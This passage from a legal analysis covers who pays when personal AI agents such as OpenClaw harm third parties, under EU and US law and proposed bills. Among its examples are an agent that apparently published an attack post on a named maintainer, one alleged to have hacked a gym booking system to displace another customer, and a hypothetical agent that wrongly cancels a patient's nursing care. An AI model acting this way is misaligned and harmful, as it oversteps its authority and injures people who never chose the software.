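Finally, fear of liability could make volunteers quit. In 2023, the Python Software Foundation, which supports the programming language Python, warned that an early draft of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act might make it impossible in practice to keep offering Python in Europe. The foundation had an interest in the outcome, so its warning isn't proof, but volunteers who gain little from their work do have a reason to quit if one serious lawsuit could take their home.

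A statute can protect unpaid open-source contributors more effectively than a licence can, because it can limit claims by people who never accepted the licence. The American Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields unpaid volunteers for non-profits from liability for ordinary negligence within their responsibilities, but not for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Now that OpenClaw has a non-profit foundation, some of its unpaid maintainers might qualify. Someone who sends in one correction less clearly counts as a volunteer for the foundation under the Act. The Act doesn't protect the non-profit itself, so an injured person can still sue it.

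### Defaults, sponsors and the victim's loss

The argument about control is weaker for choices developers make before anyone downloads the software. OpenClaw's maintainers chose to let commands run without approval prompts by default, and most users leave most software settings alone. Holding a developer responsible for a careless default is different from holding her responsible for everything strangers later do with her code.

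The argument about money depends on who the developer is. OpenClaw began as one man's weekend project but had outgrown that by mid-2026. In announcing its foundation, OpenClaw lists ten full-time staff and names OpenAI and the University of Michigan among its major donors. It also claims that users create 4.5 million new agents a week. Steinberger now leads a team inside OpenAI and still makes the project's technical decisions. An organisation with staff, donors and a finance manager can seek insurance, but a foundation with ten employees might struggle to insure against mistakes by millions of agents whose configurations it can't see.

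A victim loses the same amount whether the software was free or expensive. American courts faced a similar problem when people sued charity hospitals. In *Powers v. Massachusetts Homoeopathic Hospital* (1901), a federal appeals court ruled that patients who accepted a charity's care gave up claims for its staff's negligence. This reasoning couldn't easily cover people who had accepted nothing. In 1942, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a private nurse's award against a charity hospital where a student nurse had injured her with a swinging door. Some of the judges stressed that she was a stranger to the charity, while others wanted to abolish charities' immunity. Most states later abolished or greatly reduced this immunity, partly because charities could buy insurance.

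These arguments support giving individual contributors more protection than organisations, and suggest looking for someone else who can pay. In *Open Source Should Come With Warranties* (2020), Mitchell proposes that the companies relying on open-source projects, rather than the developers, should provide the warranties. EU law now does something similar.

### Where EU law draws the line

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain kinds of harm caused by defects. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity".

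Under the directive's recitals (its introductory notes), putting code in an open repository doesn't normally count as commercial activity. Charging a price for software does, and so does supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Supply by a non-profit is in principle not commercial, but it can become so. A company may also be acting commercially when it gives a product away, for example to attract customers to something else it sells.

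The exclusion covers the volunteer but not a manufacturer that builds the free software into a commercial product. A person injured by a defect in the volunteer's code can claim from that manufacturer. The volunteer isn't liable under the directive because they never put a product on the market.

The Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as connected devices and software. Public authorities enforce it, and it doesn't itself provide compensation for victims. Manufacturers must assess security risks, fix vulnerabilities during a support period, and check the components they use, including open-source ones. Their duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026, and most of the other rules take effect on 11 December 2027.

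The Act creates a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward, for organisations that support open-source software without selling it. A steward is a legal person, such as a foundation, that provides sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. It must have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. If it helps to develop the software, it must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities. The authorities can't fine a steward for breaking these rules, whereas a manufacturer can face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

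### Four versions of the same agent

The table applies both laws to one open-source agent as different people supply it.

| Who supplies the agent | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist, free of charge | Excluded | No duties |
| A non-profit foundation with corporate sponsors, free of charge | Probably excluded, unless it supplies the agent commercially | Probably a steward |
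| A company selling a hosted version | Covered | A manufacturer if the service includes an app or other product; a purely web-based service is usually outside the Act |
| A company building the agent into its own commercial product | Covered, including for defects in the open-source part | A manufacturer, with a duty to check the open-source part |

The hobbyist's exclusion removes strict liability under the directive, but national negligence law still applies. If a hobbyist knew that a bug was sending private files to random contacts and ignored it for months, an injured contact could sue for carelessness, and the "as is" clause wouldn't be a good defence against her.

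OpenClaw's foundation is harder to classify. Under the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, how a project finances its development doesn't decide whether its software is commercial, and donations don't make it commercial if the recipient doesn't intend to make a profit. OpenAI's support therefore probably isn't enough to make the foundation a manufacturer. A claimant could argue that the free software serves its sponsors' business interests, especially since its creator works for one of them, but the directive concerns whether the foundation itself supplies the software commercially. The claimant's case would be much stronger if the foundation began selling a certified edition or a hosting plan.

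The directive's exclusion does not protect a company that hosts an agent and charges for it. The directive covers software whether customers download it or use it over the internet. If the host markets the service under its own name, the law can treat it as the manufacturer, even if it wrote almost none of the code.

Microsoft's Scout would be an example of bundling. It is a set of agents for businesses that, according to OpenClaw, use the project's technology. If a defect in the open-source part caused harm of a kind that the directive covers, the injured person could claim from Microsoft without identifying the volunteer who wrote the faulty code. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw with NVIDIA's own models and security software, is a less clear example. If NVIDIA gave it away, a court would have to decide whether it did so in the course of its chip business.

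A company that paid such a claim might try to recover the money from the open-source developers. The "as is" clause would matter in that dispute because the company, unlike the victim, took a copy of the software under the licence. In Mitchell's similar example, a court might make Sam, who reposted the golf-cart software, pay Harry and then reject Sam's claim against Dana because Sam had seen her disclaimer.

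## When the developer must pay: product liability

An "as is" clause may not bind a third party, but the third party still needs a legal ground for making the developer pay. Product liability can be that ground, and for some defects the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Courts took more than a century to allow these claims from people who had no contract with the manufacturer, and product liability still covers only some kinds of loss.

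### How outsiders gained a claim against manufacturers

In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English mail coach broke down and lamed its driver. Wright had promised the Postmaster General to keep the coach in good repair but had made no such promise to the driver, so the court rejected the driver's claim. Lord Abinger, one of the judges, thought it would be absurd to let the driver sue, because then any passenger, or even someone passing along the road, could sue when a coach overturned.

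New York's highest court abandoned that approach in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer and was hurt when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another company but could have found the weak wood by inspecting it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care, with or without a contract, if its product will probably endanger people if made carelessly and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it.

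MacPherson still had to prove carelessness. In 1963, the Supreme Court of California dropped that requirement for people using a defective product, and six years later, in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.*, it did the same for bystanders. A nearly new Rambler had swerved across the road into an oncoming car, apparently because its drive shaft came loose. The court allowed claims by people in both cars. It thought bystanders should get, if anything, "greater protection than the consumer or user", because a buyer can inspect a car or choose a reputable make, while an oncoming driver can do neither.

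Someone who receives an agent's email is in much the same position as the oncoming driver. She didn't choose the software, couldn't test it, and may not know it exists.

### Disclaimers and harm to persons

Under American product law, some disclaimers also don't bind the people who accepted them. Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, disclaimers, limits on remedies and buyers' waivers don't bar or reduce an otherwise valid claim "for harm to persons" against a seller or distributor of a new product. If a defective agent physically injured its own user, the developer couldn't rely on the disclaimer she accepted, and it would have even less reason to rely on it against a third party.

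The section doesn't protect claims for purely financial loss. It applies only to commercial suppliers, which probably leaves out a hobbyist who posts code online. It also applies only to products. Many states enforce a gym's waiver because the gym provides a service, so a company that hosts an agent has reason to argue that it also provides a service.

### Is an agent a product?

The Restatement defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially. It also counts other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Software doesn't fit this definition easily. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial. A man released under that system had been accused of killing her son. A federal appeals court held that the algorithm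 wasn't a product, partly because the foundation didn't distribute it commercially and partly because the algorithm supplied information and guidance.

A judge in Florida ruled the other way. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that software isn't a product and that the First Amendment protected what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the product claim proceed. According to AI Standard of Care's *AI product liability*, she treated the app as a product to the extent the claims concerned defects in the app and not "ideas or expressions within the app". The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court had reviewed the ruling or a jury had decided whether the app was defective.

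UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* takes *Garcia* as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. That seems to describe the trend accurately, but *Garcia* is one trial judge's ruling and doesn't bind other courts. In October 2026, Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, still called it "unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, also found few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents.

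The distinction in *Garcia* would shape any claim against an agent's developer. If Scott Shambaugh complained that the agent MJ Rathbun's post was unfair, a court following *Garcia* would probably reject that as a product claim because it concerns expression. A stronger complaint would be that the software could publish an attack on a named person without showing it to anyone first. That complaint is about a feature, like a complaint about a car's brakes, although the developer would answer that all the harm still came from the words.

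### A missing confirmation step as a defect

Suppose a woman manages her elderly father's home care from her inbox. She asks her AI agent to cancel subscriptions she no longer uses. The agent mistakes the nursing service's weekly email for a subscription notice and writes to the service to cancel the visits. Nobody comes to give her father his insulin, and he spends four days in hospital. He has suffered a physical injury, and he never accepted a disclaimer.

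The father's lawyer would probably argue that the agent's design was defective because it had no confirmation step before sending messages that are hard to undo. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts in some states also consider whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Restatement's test resembles negligence because both depend on what a sensible designer would have done. "Strict" liability therefore helps the father less here than it would with a manufacturing flaw.

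An alternative design is easy to find. The agent could ask the user before sending a message that cancels something. If it sends sixty messages a week and three of them cancel something, the user has to tap three times. OpenClaw already has settings that require approval for some actions, and Shortwave's founder has suggested a similar step for email, so a developer could hardly claim that nobody knew how to build an approval step.

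The developer could make a better argument that the confirmation step might not work. People who see too many prompts learn to click "yes" without reading. Software may also misjudge which messages are irreversible, and an agent that mistakes a serious cancellation for a newsletter cancellation might not prompt the user at all. The father could answer that the agent should require confirmation before every cancellation. But a rule broad enough to catch every serious mistake would also interrupt many harmless tasks, and a jury would have to weigh those interruptions against the injury.

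The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, proposes in its *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026) to list human control mechanisms among the factors that make an AI model defective. This would help the father because the court would have to consider the missing step, though the bill would not settle how many prompts are reasonable.

#### When the user declined the safety feature

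*Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999) is relevant if the developer had offered the step and the daughter had left it off. A coach company had declined an optional alarm that sounded when its buses reversed, because the noise would annoy neighbours. A bus then backed into one of the company's drivers in its yard. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer. It held that leaving off an optional safety device isn't a defect if the buyer knows the product and the device thoroughly, the product is reasonably safe without the device in some normal uses, and the buyer is well placed to weigh the risks of its own use.

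The injured driver hadn't declined the alarm, but *Scarangella* shows that a buyer's choice can affect another person's product claim. The court held that a product sold without the alarm to such an informed buyer wasn't defective. That left the driver without a claim against the manufacturer, although the court didn't hold that she had accepted a risk.

A developer would have trouble applying that rule to most users of personal agents. The coach company ran buses for a living and knew its own yard, whereas the daughter may have clicked past a general warning without learning that approvals existed. The developer would have a stronger argument against an injured third party if the agent's user were a software engineer who had read about approvals, tried them and switched them off. The argument would be weaker if the developer had shipped the agent with approvals off and relied on users to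 find the setting.

#### Showing that the defect caused the harm

The father must also show that a confirmation step would probably have prevented the injury. Most daughters would have stopped at a prompt reading "Cancel all nursing visits from Monday?" But if her records showed that she approved every prompt within a second, the developer could argue that another prompt would have made no difference.

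The developer might add that nobody could have foreseen this particular mistake. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on personal injuries caused by autonomous agents, argues that a novel or obscure causal path shouldn't excuse developers. This is persuasive for the nursing visits, because a designer who may not predict that an agent will mistake them for a newsletter can still easily predict that an agent with access to email will sometimes cancel the wrong thing.

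Other defects are harder to prove. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) calls proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" because companies keep their design, training and safety choices inside their laboratories. That overstates the difficulty of proving that a prompt is missing, which anyone who uses the software can see, but it is more accurate for a claim that training made the model careless. Even then, a court may be able to infer a fault from what happened. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) notes that many scholars nevertheless doubt that developers and deployers should be liable in tort, because they assume AI is uniquely disruptive.

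If the fault lies in the model, the developer of the agent may blame the model provider. *MacPherson* gives little support for treating that as a complete defence, because the court held Buick liable for a defective wheel that another company had made. An agent's developer usually can't inspect a model as Buick could have inspected the wheel, but it can test how the model behaves with an inbox.

### Losses that product law leaves out

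Suppose instead that the agent mistakes a caterer's email for a subscription notice and cancels a party. The caterer, who has already bought $3,000 of ingredients for the order, throws away the food, and the daughter refuses to pay. The software has the same defect, but the caterer may have no product claim against the developer.

American product law generally compensates bodily injury, damage to property other than the product, and financial losses that follow from either. The father could claim his hospital bills and lost earnings. The caterer's loss is probably a pure economic loss, because its food was in perfect condition when the agent sent the message and the caterer chose to throw it away. Under the economic loss rule, courts usually refuse to compensate such a loss in negligence or product liability, so the caterer would have to rely on its contract with the daughter.

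The rule has two justifications. One is that when a product merely breaks or disappoints its buyer, the loss belongs in contract law because the buyer could have negotiated a warranty or paid less. The US Supreme Court used this reasoning in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about faulty ship turbines. It doesn't justify rejecting a stranger's claim, because the stranger never had a chance to negotiate with the manufacturer.

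When strangers sue over purely financial losses, courts worry about where liability would end. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak from a storage site drove thousands of people from their homes for months, and local businesses lost their customers. The Supreme Court of California rejected the businesses' negligence claims for purely financial losses. If the businesses could recover, their suppliers might too, and then the suppliers' suppliers, with no obvious stopping point.

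This worry is reasonable for an agent that spreads a false rumour about a bank, since thousands of people might lose money. It is much weaker for the caterer, because the agent wrote to one business and caused one loss of a predictable kind. California sometimes allows such a claim when the defendant's work was meant to affect a particular person, but a developer who has never heard of the caterer could argue that its work was not meant to affect the caterer in particular.

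Most of the documented harms from agents in early 2026 fall outside product liability law for similar reasons. The Swiss businessman's 24,000 francs was a disappointed expectation. Chris Boyd's contacts lost time, and tort law seldom compensates people for lost time alone. Someone whose reputation is injured usually has to sue for defamation, and someone whose emails are disclosed has to sue under privacy law. So the rules under which a user's disclaimer most clearly has no effect apply mainly to injuries that personal agents seldom cause.

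### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier to sue over software but keeps much of the same limit on losses. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive it replaces. Article 4(1) now lists software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* cites a recital that treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

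The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December 2026", the date in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Because the old directive stops applying to products placed on the market from 9 December, neither regime would have covered a product launched that day. A correction published on 7 May 2026 closed the gap by changing the date. An agent that a company put on the market earlier in 2026 stays under the old rules, though a later version with substantial changes may count as a new product.

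#### Who can claim, and for what

Article 5 gives a claim to "any natural person" who suffers damage from a defective product. Nobody needs a contract with the manufacturer, but companies can't claim for their own losses. Article 6 lists three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
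- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for professional purposes

The claim covers financial losses that result from this damage. The father with the cancelled nurse could recover his medical costs. If an agent deleted a shared family photo album, the user's sister could claim for her lost pictures, whereas an American court might not regard them as property. The caterer could recover nothing under the directive, and neither could Shambaugh, unless such an attack caused a medically recognised psychological injury. Article 6 covers data that an agent destroys or corrupts, but not data that it only discloses, which falls under data protection law.

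#### Proving the defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the effect of other connected products, and any ability to keep learning after sale. The victim doesn't have to design a safer alternative, but if other agents have a confirmation step, that would help show what people can expect.

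The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but two articles make this easier. Under Article 9, a person who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or logs, with protection for trade secrets. Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, or if the victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use. If an agent cancels a nurse when asked to cancel subscriptions, that might count as an obvious malfunction.

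The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can rebut each presumption. It has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though this would hardly excuse a missing prompt.

#### What happens to the user's disclaimer

Article 15 of the directive prevents a contract term from limiting or excluding liability to the injured person. This applies to users as well as third parties, so a $100 cap in the terms of service wouldn't limit a user's compensation for an injury under the directive.

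Under Article 13, a developer's liability to a third party doesn't shrink because somebody else's act also contributed to the damage. If the daughter had ignored a warning, her father could still claim his full loss from the developer, which might then seek a contribution from her under national law. If she were injured herself, her own claim could be reduced because of her fault. EU law therefore does more than *Scarangella* to keep a user's carelessness from affecting a third party's compensation, though a court could still consider available safety features when deciding whether the product was defective.

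Article 15 doesn't expressly ban an indemnity that makes the user repay the developer, so a consumer would have to challenge one under the separate rules on unfair terms.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which Article 22 requires member states to pass by 9 December 2026. If a state misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. When the developer is outside the EU, Article 8 also allows claims against its importer or authorised representative. There may be no importer or representative, however, if the user downloaded the agent directly from an American website.

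### The AI LEAD Act

American reformers have proposed changing the law on both product liability and economic loss. The most detailed proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It had not become law by August 2026. That month, Axios described the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images, as the main federal AI-specific law enacted so far. If the AI LEAD Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

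The bill classifies AI systems as products and would let people sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises, or a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. For defective and unreasonably dangerous products, section 101(d) would write the rule from *Elmore* into federal law, making the developer strictly liable even if it took all possible care and the victim had no contract with it. The definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the system, so a developer couldn't easily escape liability by showing that it never planned them.

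The definition of harm is the biggest change for outsiders. It includes "financial or reputational injury" and serious distress, so the caterer's $3,000 loss and damage to a maintainer's reputation would both count.

The table compares the three sets of rules for losses to outsiders, assuming that the person proves a defect and a causal link.

| Outsider's loss | Existing American product law | EU directive | AI LEAD Act |
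|---|---|---|---|
| Father's stay in hospital | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sister's deleted family photographs | Uncertain, because data may not count as property | Covered | Probably covered |
| Caterer's wasted $3,000 | Generally excluded | Excluded | Counts as harm, but a company may be unable to sue |
| Reputation damaged by a false post | Generally left to defamation law | Excluded | Covered |
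| An hour spent deleting messages | Generally excluded | Excluded | Doubtful, unless it also caused a financial loss |

The bill's drafting leaves it unclear whether companies can sue. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and it defines a claimant as any person, which includes corporations. But section 301 gives the right to sue to government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals. So a caterer could sue if she worked under her own name, but might not be able to if she had formed a company.

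Section 201 prohibits developers from using contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability under the bill, and makes such terms unenforceable. Like Article 15 of the EU directive, this mostly helps the people who accept the terms. Section 201 doesn't mention indemnities, so a developer could argue that requiring a user to repay the damages the developer paid neither waives the victim's rights nor limits the developer's liability to the victim.

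#### Weak points for outsiders and users

Under section 101(c), a developer isn't liable for failing to warn about a risk that is "open and obvious to the user", even if it wasn't obvious to the victim. If every user knows that agents sometimes message the wrong person, a stranger who didn't know could lose her failure-to-warn claim. She could still argue that the design was defective.

Users of personal agents might have more to fear from section 302. Under the bill, anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes, is a "deployer". Deployers are normally liable only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that they can seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent. But if the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the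 deployer "may be held liable to the same extent". A court could therefore make the daughter pay for a defect she didn't create. She would have a right to recover the money from the developer, but she would get little back if the developer were bankrupt.

The bill has no exclusion for free software either. Anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system is a developer, so an unpaid contributor to OpenClaw might face the same claims as OpenAI. The bill is also unclear about design defects. Victims have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed unless the design is "manifestly unreasonable". Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill doesn't define that phrase.

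### Bills on hacking agents and strict liability

On 29 September 2026, Hawley announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill with Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill.

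The bill responds to a gap in the main American hacking law, which requires proof of intent. It is hard to prove that a company or user intended a break-in that an agent carried out unprompted. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes the Houston law professor Gabriel Weil on agents' acts that would be criminal if a person committed them: "And yet no one could be liable under current law." As Stanciuc describes it, the bill would require developers to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Roll Call's account has developers liable for recklessness, which is harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable steps, so the exact standard will matter a great deal to victims.

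The people it would protect are usually third parties. Axios reports that an Australian user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The gym and the displaced customer are the kind of outsiders who might benefit from a similar law in America. Boyd's contacts would not be, because the agent used an account he had given it. Neither Roll Call nor Graham reports any limit on waivers in the bill. That matters little to a hacked business that never signed a waiver, but a company might still pass its costs to the user through an indemnity.

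Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a broader rule. On 7 October 2026, she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Members of Congress use discussion drafts to get comments before formally introducing a bill. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. Neither source reports a ban on waivers. The scope of "harm" will matter more to third parties than any such ban, because strict liability wouldn't help the caterer unless the final text also covered financial loss.

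### Objections to making developers pay

Several Republican senators at Hawley's hearing on 30 September resisted new rules for AI because they feared falling behind China. The AI LEAD Act's sponsors reply in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* that the bill doesn't prescribe how companies develop AI and leaves them free to innovate. Liability leaves more room for different designs than a detailed rulebook would, but a small company has to guess what a jury will later call unreasonable. The bill's undefined terms would make that harder to predict.

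A more specific objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for choices they don't control. The daughter decides which inbox to connect and what to ask for, and another user may rewrite the agent's personality file. The AI LEAD Act addresses part of this problem by excusing developers from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. But a user's ordinary instructions aren't modifications, and one vague sentence can lead to a lot of harm.

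Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators at the hearing to adopt strict liability for AI developers, though he also thought existing tort law was flexible enough to cover many new situations. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Strict liability and negligence might produce the same result when a confirmation step is missing, since the step is easy to add and the danger is well known. They would differ more if a developer had tested the agent thoroughly and added sensible prompts, but the released agent still cancelled someone's nurse visit.

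## When the user must pay: negligence and responsibility for an agent's acts

The father who missed his insulin could sue his daughter as well as the developer. He may not want to, though people do sue relatives to collect from their insurance. She chose the agent, connected it to her inbox and told it to cancel things. She had also accepted a warning that agents are risky. Her acceptance doesn't bind him, but he can use it as evidence that she could have foreseen harm.

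### What accepting the warning proves

Negligence depends partly on whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen a danger and guarded against it. With a new technology, defendants can often argue that nobody knew what it might do. An OpenClaw user would struggle to argue this, because she confirms during installation that full system access is risky, and the installer records when she agreed.

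The record of the user's acceptance may help an injured outsider more than it helps the developer. A developer who relies on assumption of risk usually has to prove that the user actually understood the danger, while an outsider who sues the user for negligence only has to show what a reasonable user would have known. Ignorance is therefore a weak defense for a user who pasted in the `--accept-risk` command without seeing the warning, and a court might even count skipping the warning as careless.

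But a vague warning is weak evidence of negligence by itself. Drivers know that cars are dangerous, but they aren't negligent merely for driving. The father must identify a precaution that his daughter should have taken, and a general statement that agents are risky doesn't suggest one. Suppose the setup screen had read, "This agent can cancel appointments and services without asking you. Turn on approvals to prevent this." If she had clicked past that, she would have known about both the danger and an easy way to avoid it.

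The traditional American rule on dog bites makes a similar distinction. Owners were strictly liable for a bite only if they knew that their particular dog was dangerous, not just that dogs can bite. If the daughter's agent had already cancelled the wrong appointment once, that would be better evidence against her than any setup screen.

Burgess (2026) gives the user's acceptance more weight in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that agreeing to "own risk" terms, even long ago and without much thought, transfers responsibility for safe use to the end user and leaves the provider responsible only for serious bugs. He uses Promise Theory, a way of modelling cooperation between independent actors, in which nobody can make a promise on another's behalf. By that rule, a user can't promise that a stranger will bear the loss, and she would owe outsiders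 reasonable care even if she had never accepted any terms.

### Duty and breach

California's general rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. Running an agent on one's accounts easily counts as managing one's property. Other states impose a similar duty for physical injuries.

A user might still argue that she owed no duty because nobody could have foreseen the particular harm. Abungu (2026) proposes that courts decide duty using clear categories that favour injured people, and leave the detailed facts for breach and causation. A court could then hold that anyone who lets an agent act on other people owes them a duty of reasonable care, before examining what the daughter did.

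Whether she breached that duty depends on how likely and serious the harm was and how hard it would have been to prevent. She let the agent send messages from an inbox she also used to manage her father's care. She could have moved the care emails to another account, given the agent a list of subscriptions to cancel, or required approval for cancellations. Any of these would have taken a few minutes. Chris Boyd's morning news digest didn't require access to iMessage, so a court would want to know why he added it.

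Reasonable supervision can't mean reading every message before the agent sends it, since few people would then use an agent. But checking the sent folder that evening is a small burden for someone who has just told software to start cancelling things. A lawyer for the harmed third party could also cite the oversight clause in OpenAI's terms for its dots as a sign of what a careful user does.

Early signs of trouble make a user's inaction harder to excuse. If a user watches an agent send fifty unwanted texts and lets it continue, she is responsible for the fifty-first in a way she may not be for the first, which could have surprised her.

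Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* discusses whether individuals with little technical expertise should bear the risk of an attack they couldn't foresee, such as a prompt injection that costs a third party money. Negligence law usually wouldn't make them pay, because an ordinary person can't be expected to spot an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page. A user who let strangers message an agent with full access to her accounts would have a weaker excuse, particularly if she had seen OpenClaw's original warning that a bad prompt could trick the agent.

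### Causation and loss

The father must also show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented his injury. If the daughter had checked her sent folder that evening, she could have restored the nursing visits in time. The same check wouldn't have helped Boyd's contacts, who would already have received the texts.

Foreseeability matters here too, because courts don't hold defendants responsible for every remote result of their carelessness. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, divides AI risks into alignment failures (the system has goals other than those people gave it), capability failures (it malfunctions), and misuse. Yao attributes to Lior the argument that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when nobody could have predicted the particular one. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care but doubts that it helps to divide fault. Both the daughter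 and the developer could have foreseen that an agent might cancel the wrong thing, so foreseeability alone doesn't determine which of them should pay more.

A careless user may also owe nothing if the loss is purely financial or is only lost time. The limits on recovering for these losses protect users as well as developers, so the caterer and Boyd's contacts would find a negligence claim against the user no easier than one against the developer.

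### Employees, contractors and tools

The father wouldn't need to prove that his daughter was careless if the law treated the agent as her employee. Employers are vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised them perfectly. But people who hire an independent contractor, such as a removal firm, generally aren't liable for the contractor's carelessness. Whether a worker counts as an employee or a contractor depends largely on whether the hirer has the right to control how the work is done.

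American agency law puts software in neither group. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Desai and Riedl explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) that legal agency requires consent on both sides. The principal asks someone to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person agrees. Software can't agree. Agency law also disciplines human agents with lost pay, damages and sometimes criminal penalties, none of which can deter a program.

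This leaves the victim with one fewer person to sue. A careless employee is personally liable alongside her employer, but an AI agent has no money and no legal personality, as the position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* points out.

Treating the agent as an instrument doesn't make its user automatically liable. A driver isn't negligent if the brakes on her well-maintained car fail without warning. The father therefore has to prove that his daughter was careless. He wouldn't have to if she had hired a human assistant who made the same mistake, and it's fair to ask why using software instead should reduce her liability.

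Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, and don't want to extend it to software. Many of their safeguards depend on APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. A shop's API can reject an order that exceeds a limit or doesn't identify the buyer, whatever the agent tries to do. They would also train models to respect duties of loyalty, and have agents explain themselves so that users can prevent or correct mistakes.

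These safeguards work best when the outsider controls the interface. But almost any message can reach an inbox, and Scott Shambaugh had no way to block a blog post about himself.

*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that the company providing the service should be responsible, because the user isn't fully in charge. Model trainers, hosts and developers also shape what the agent does, and their instructions can override the user's. In the paper's example, a fictional literary agency called LitAI uses AI to pitch a new author's book to publishers. The only plausible arrangement, according to the paper, is for LitAI to be the author's legal agent and take full responsibility for its software. That makes sense for a hosted service, but when someone runs OpenClaw at home, no company plays LitAI's role.

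### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46 (AB 316) has prevented defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The rule has no exception for private individuals.

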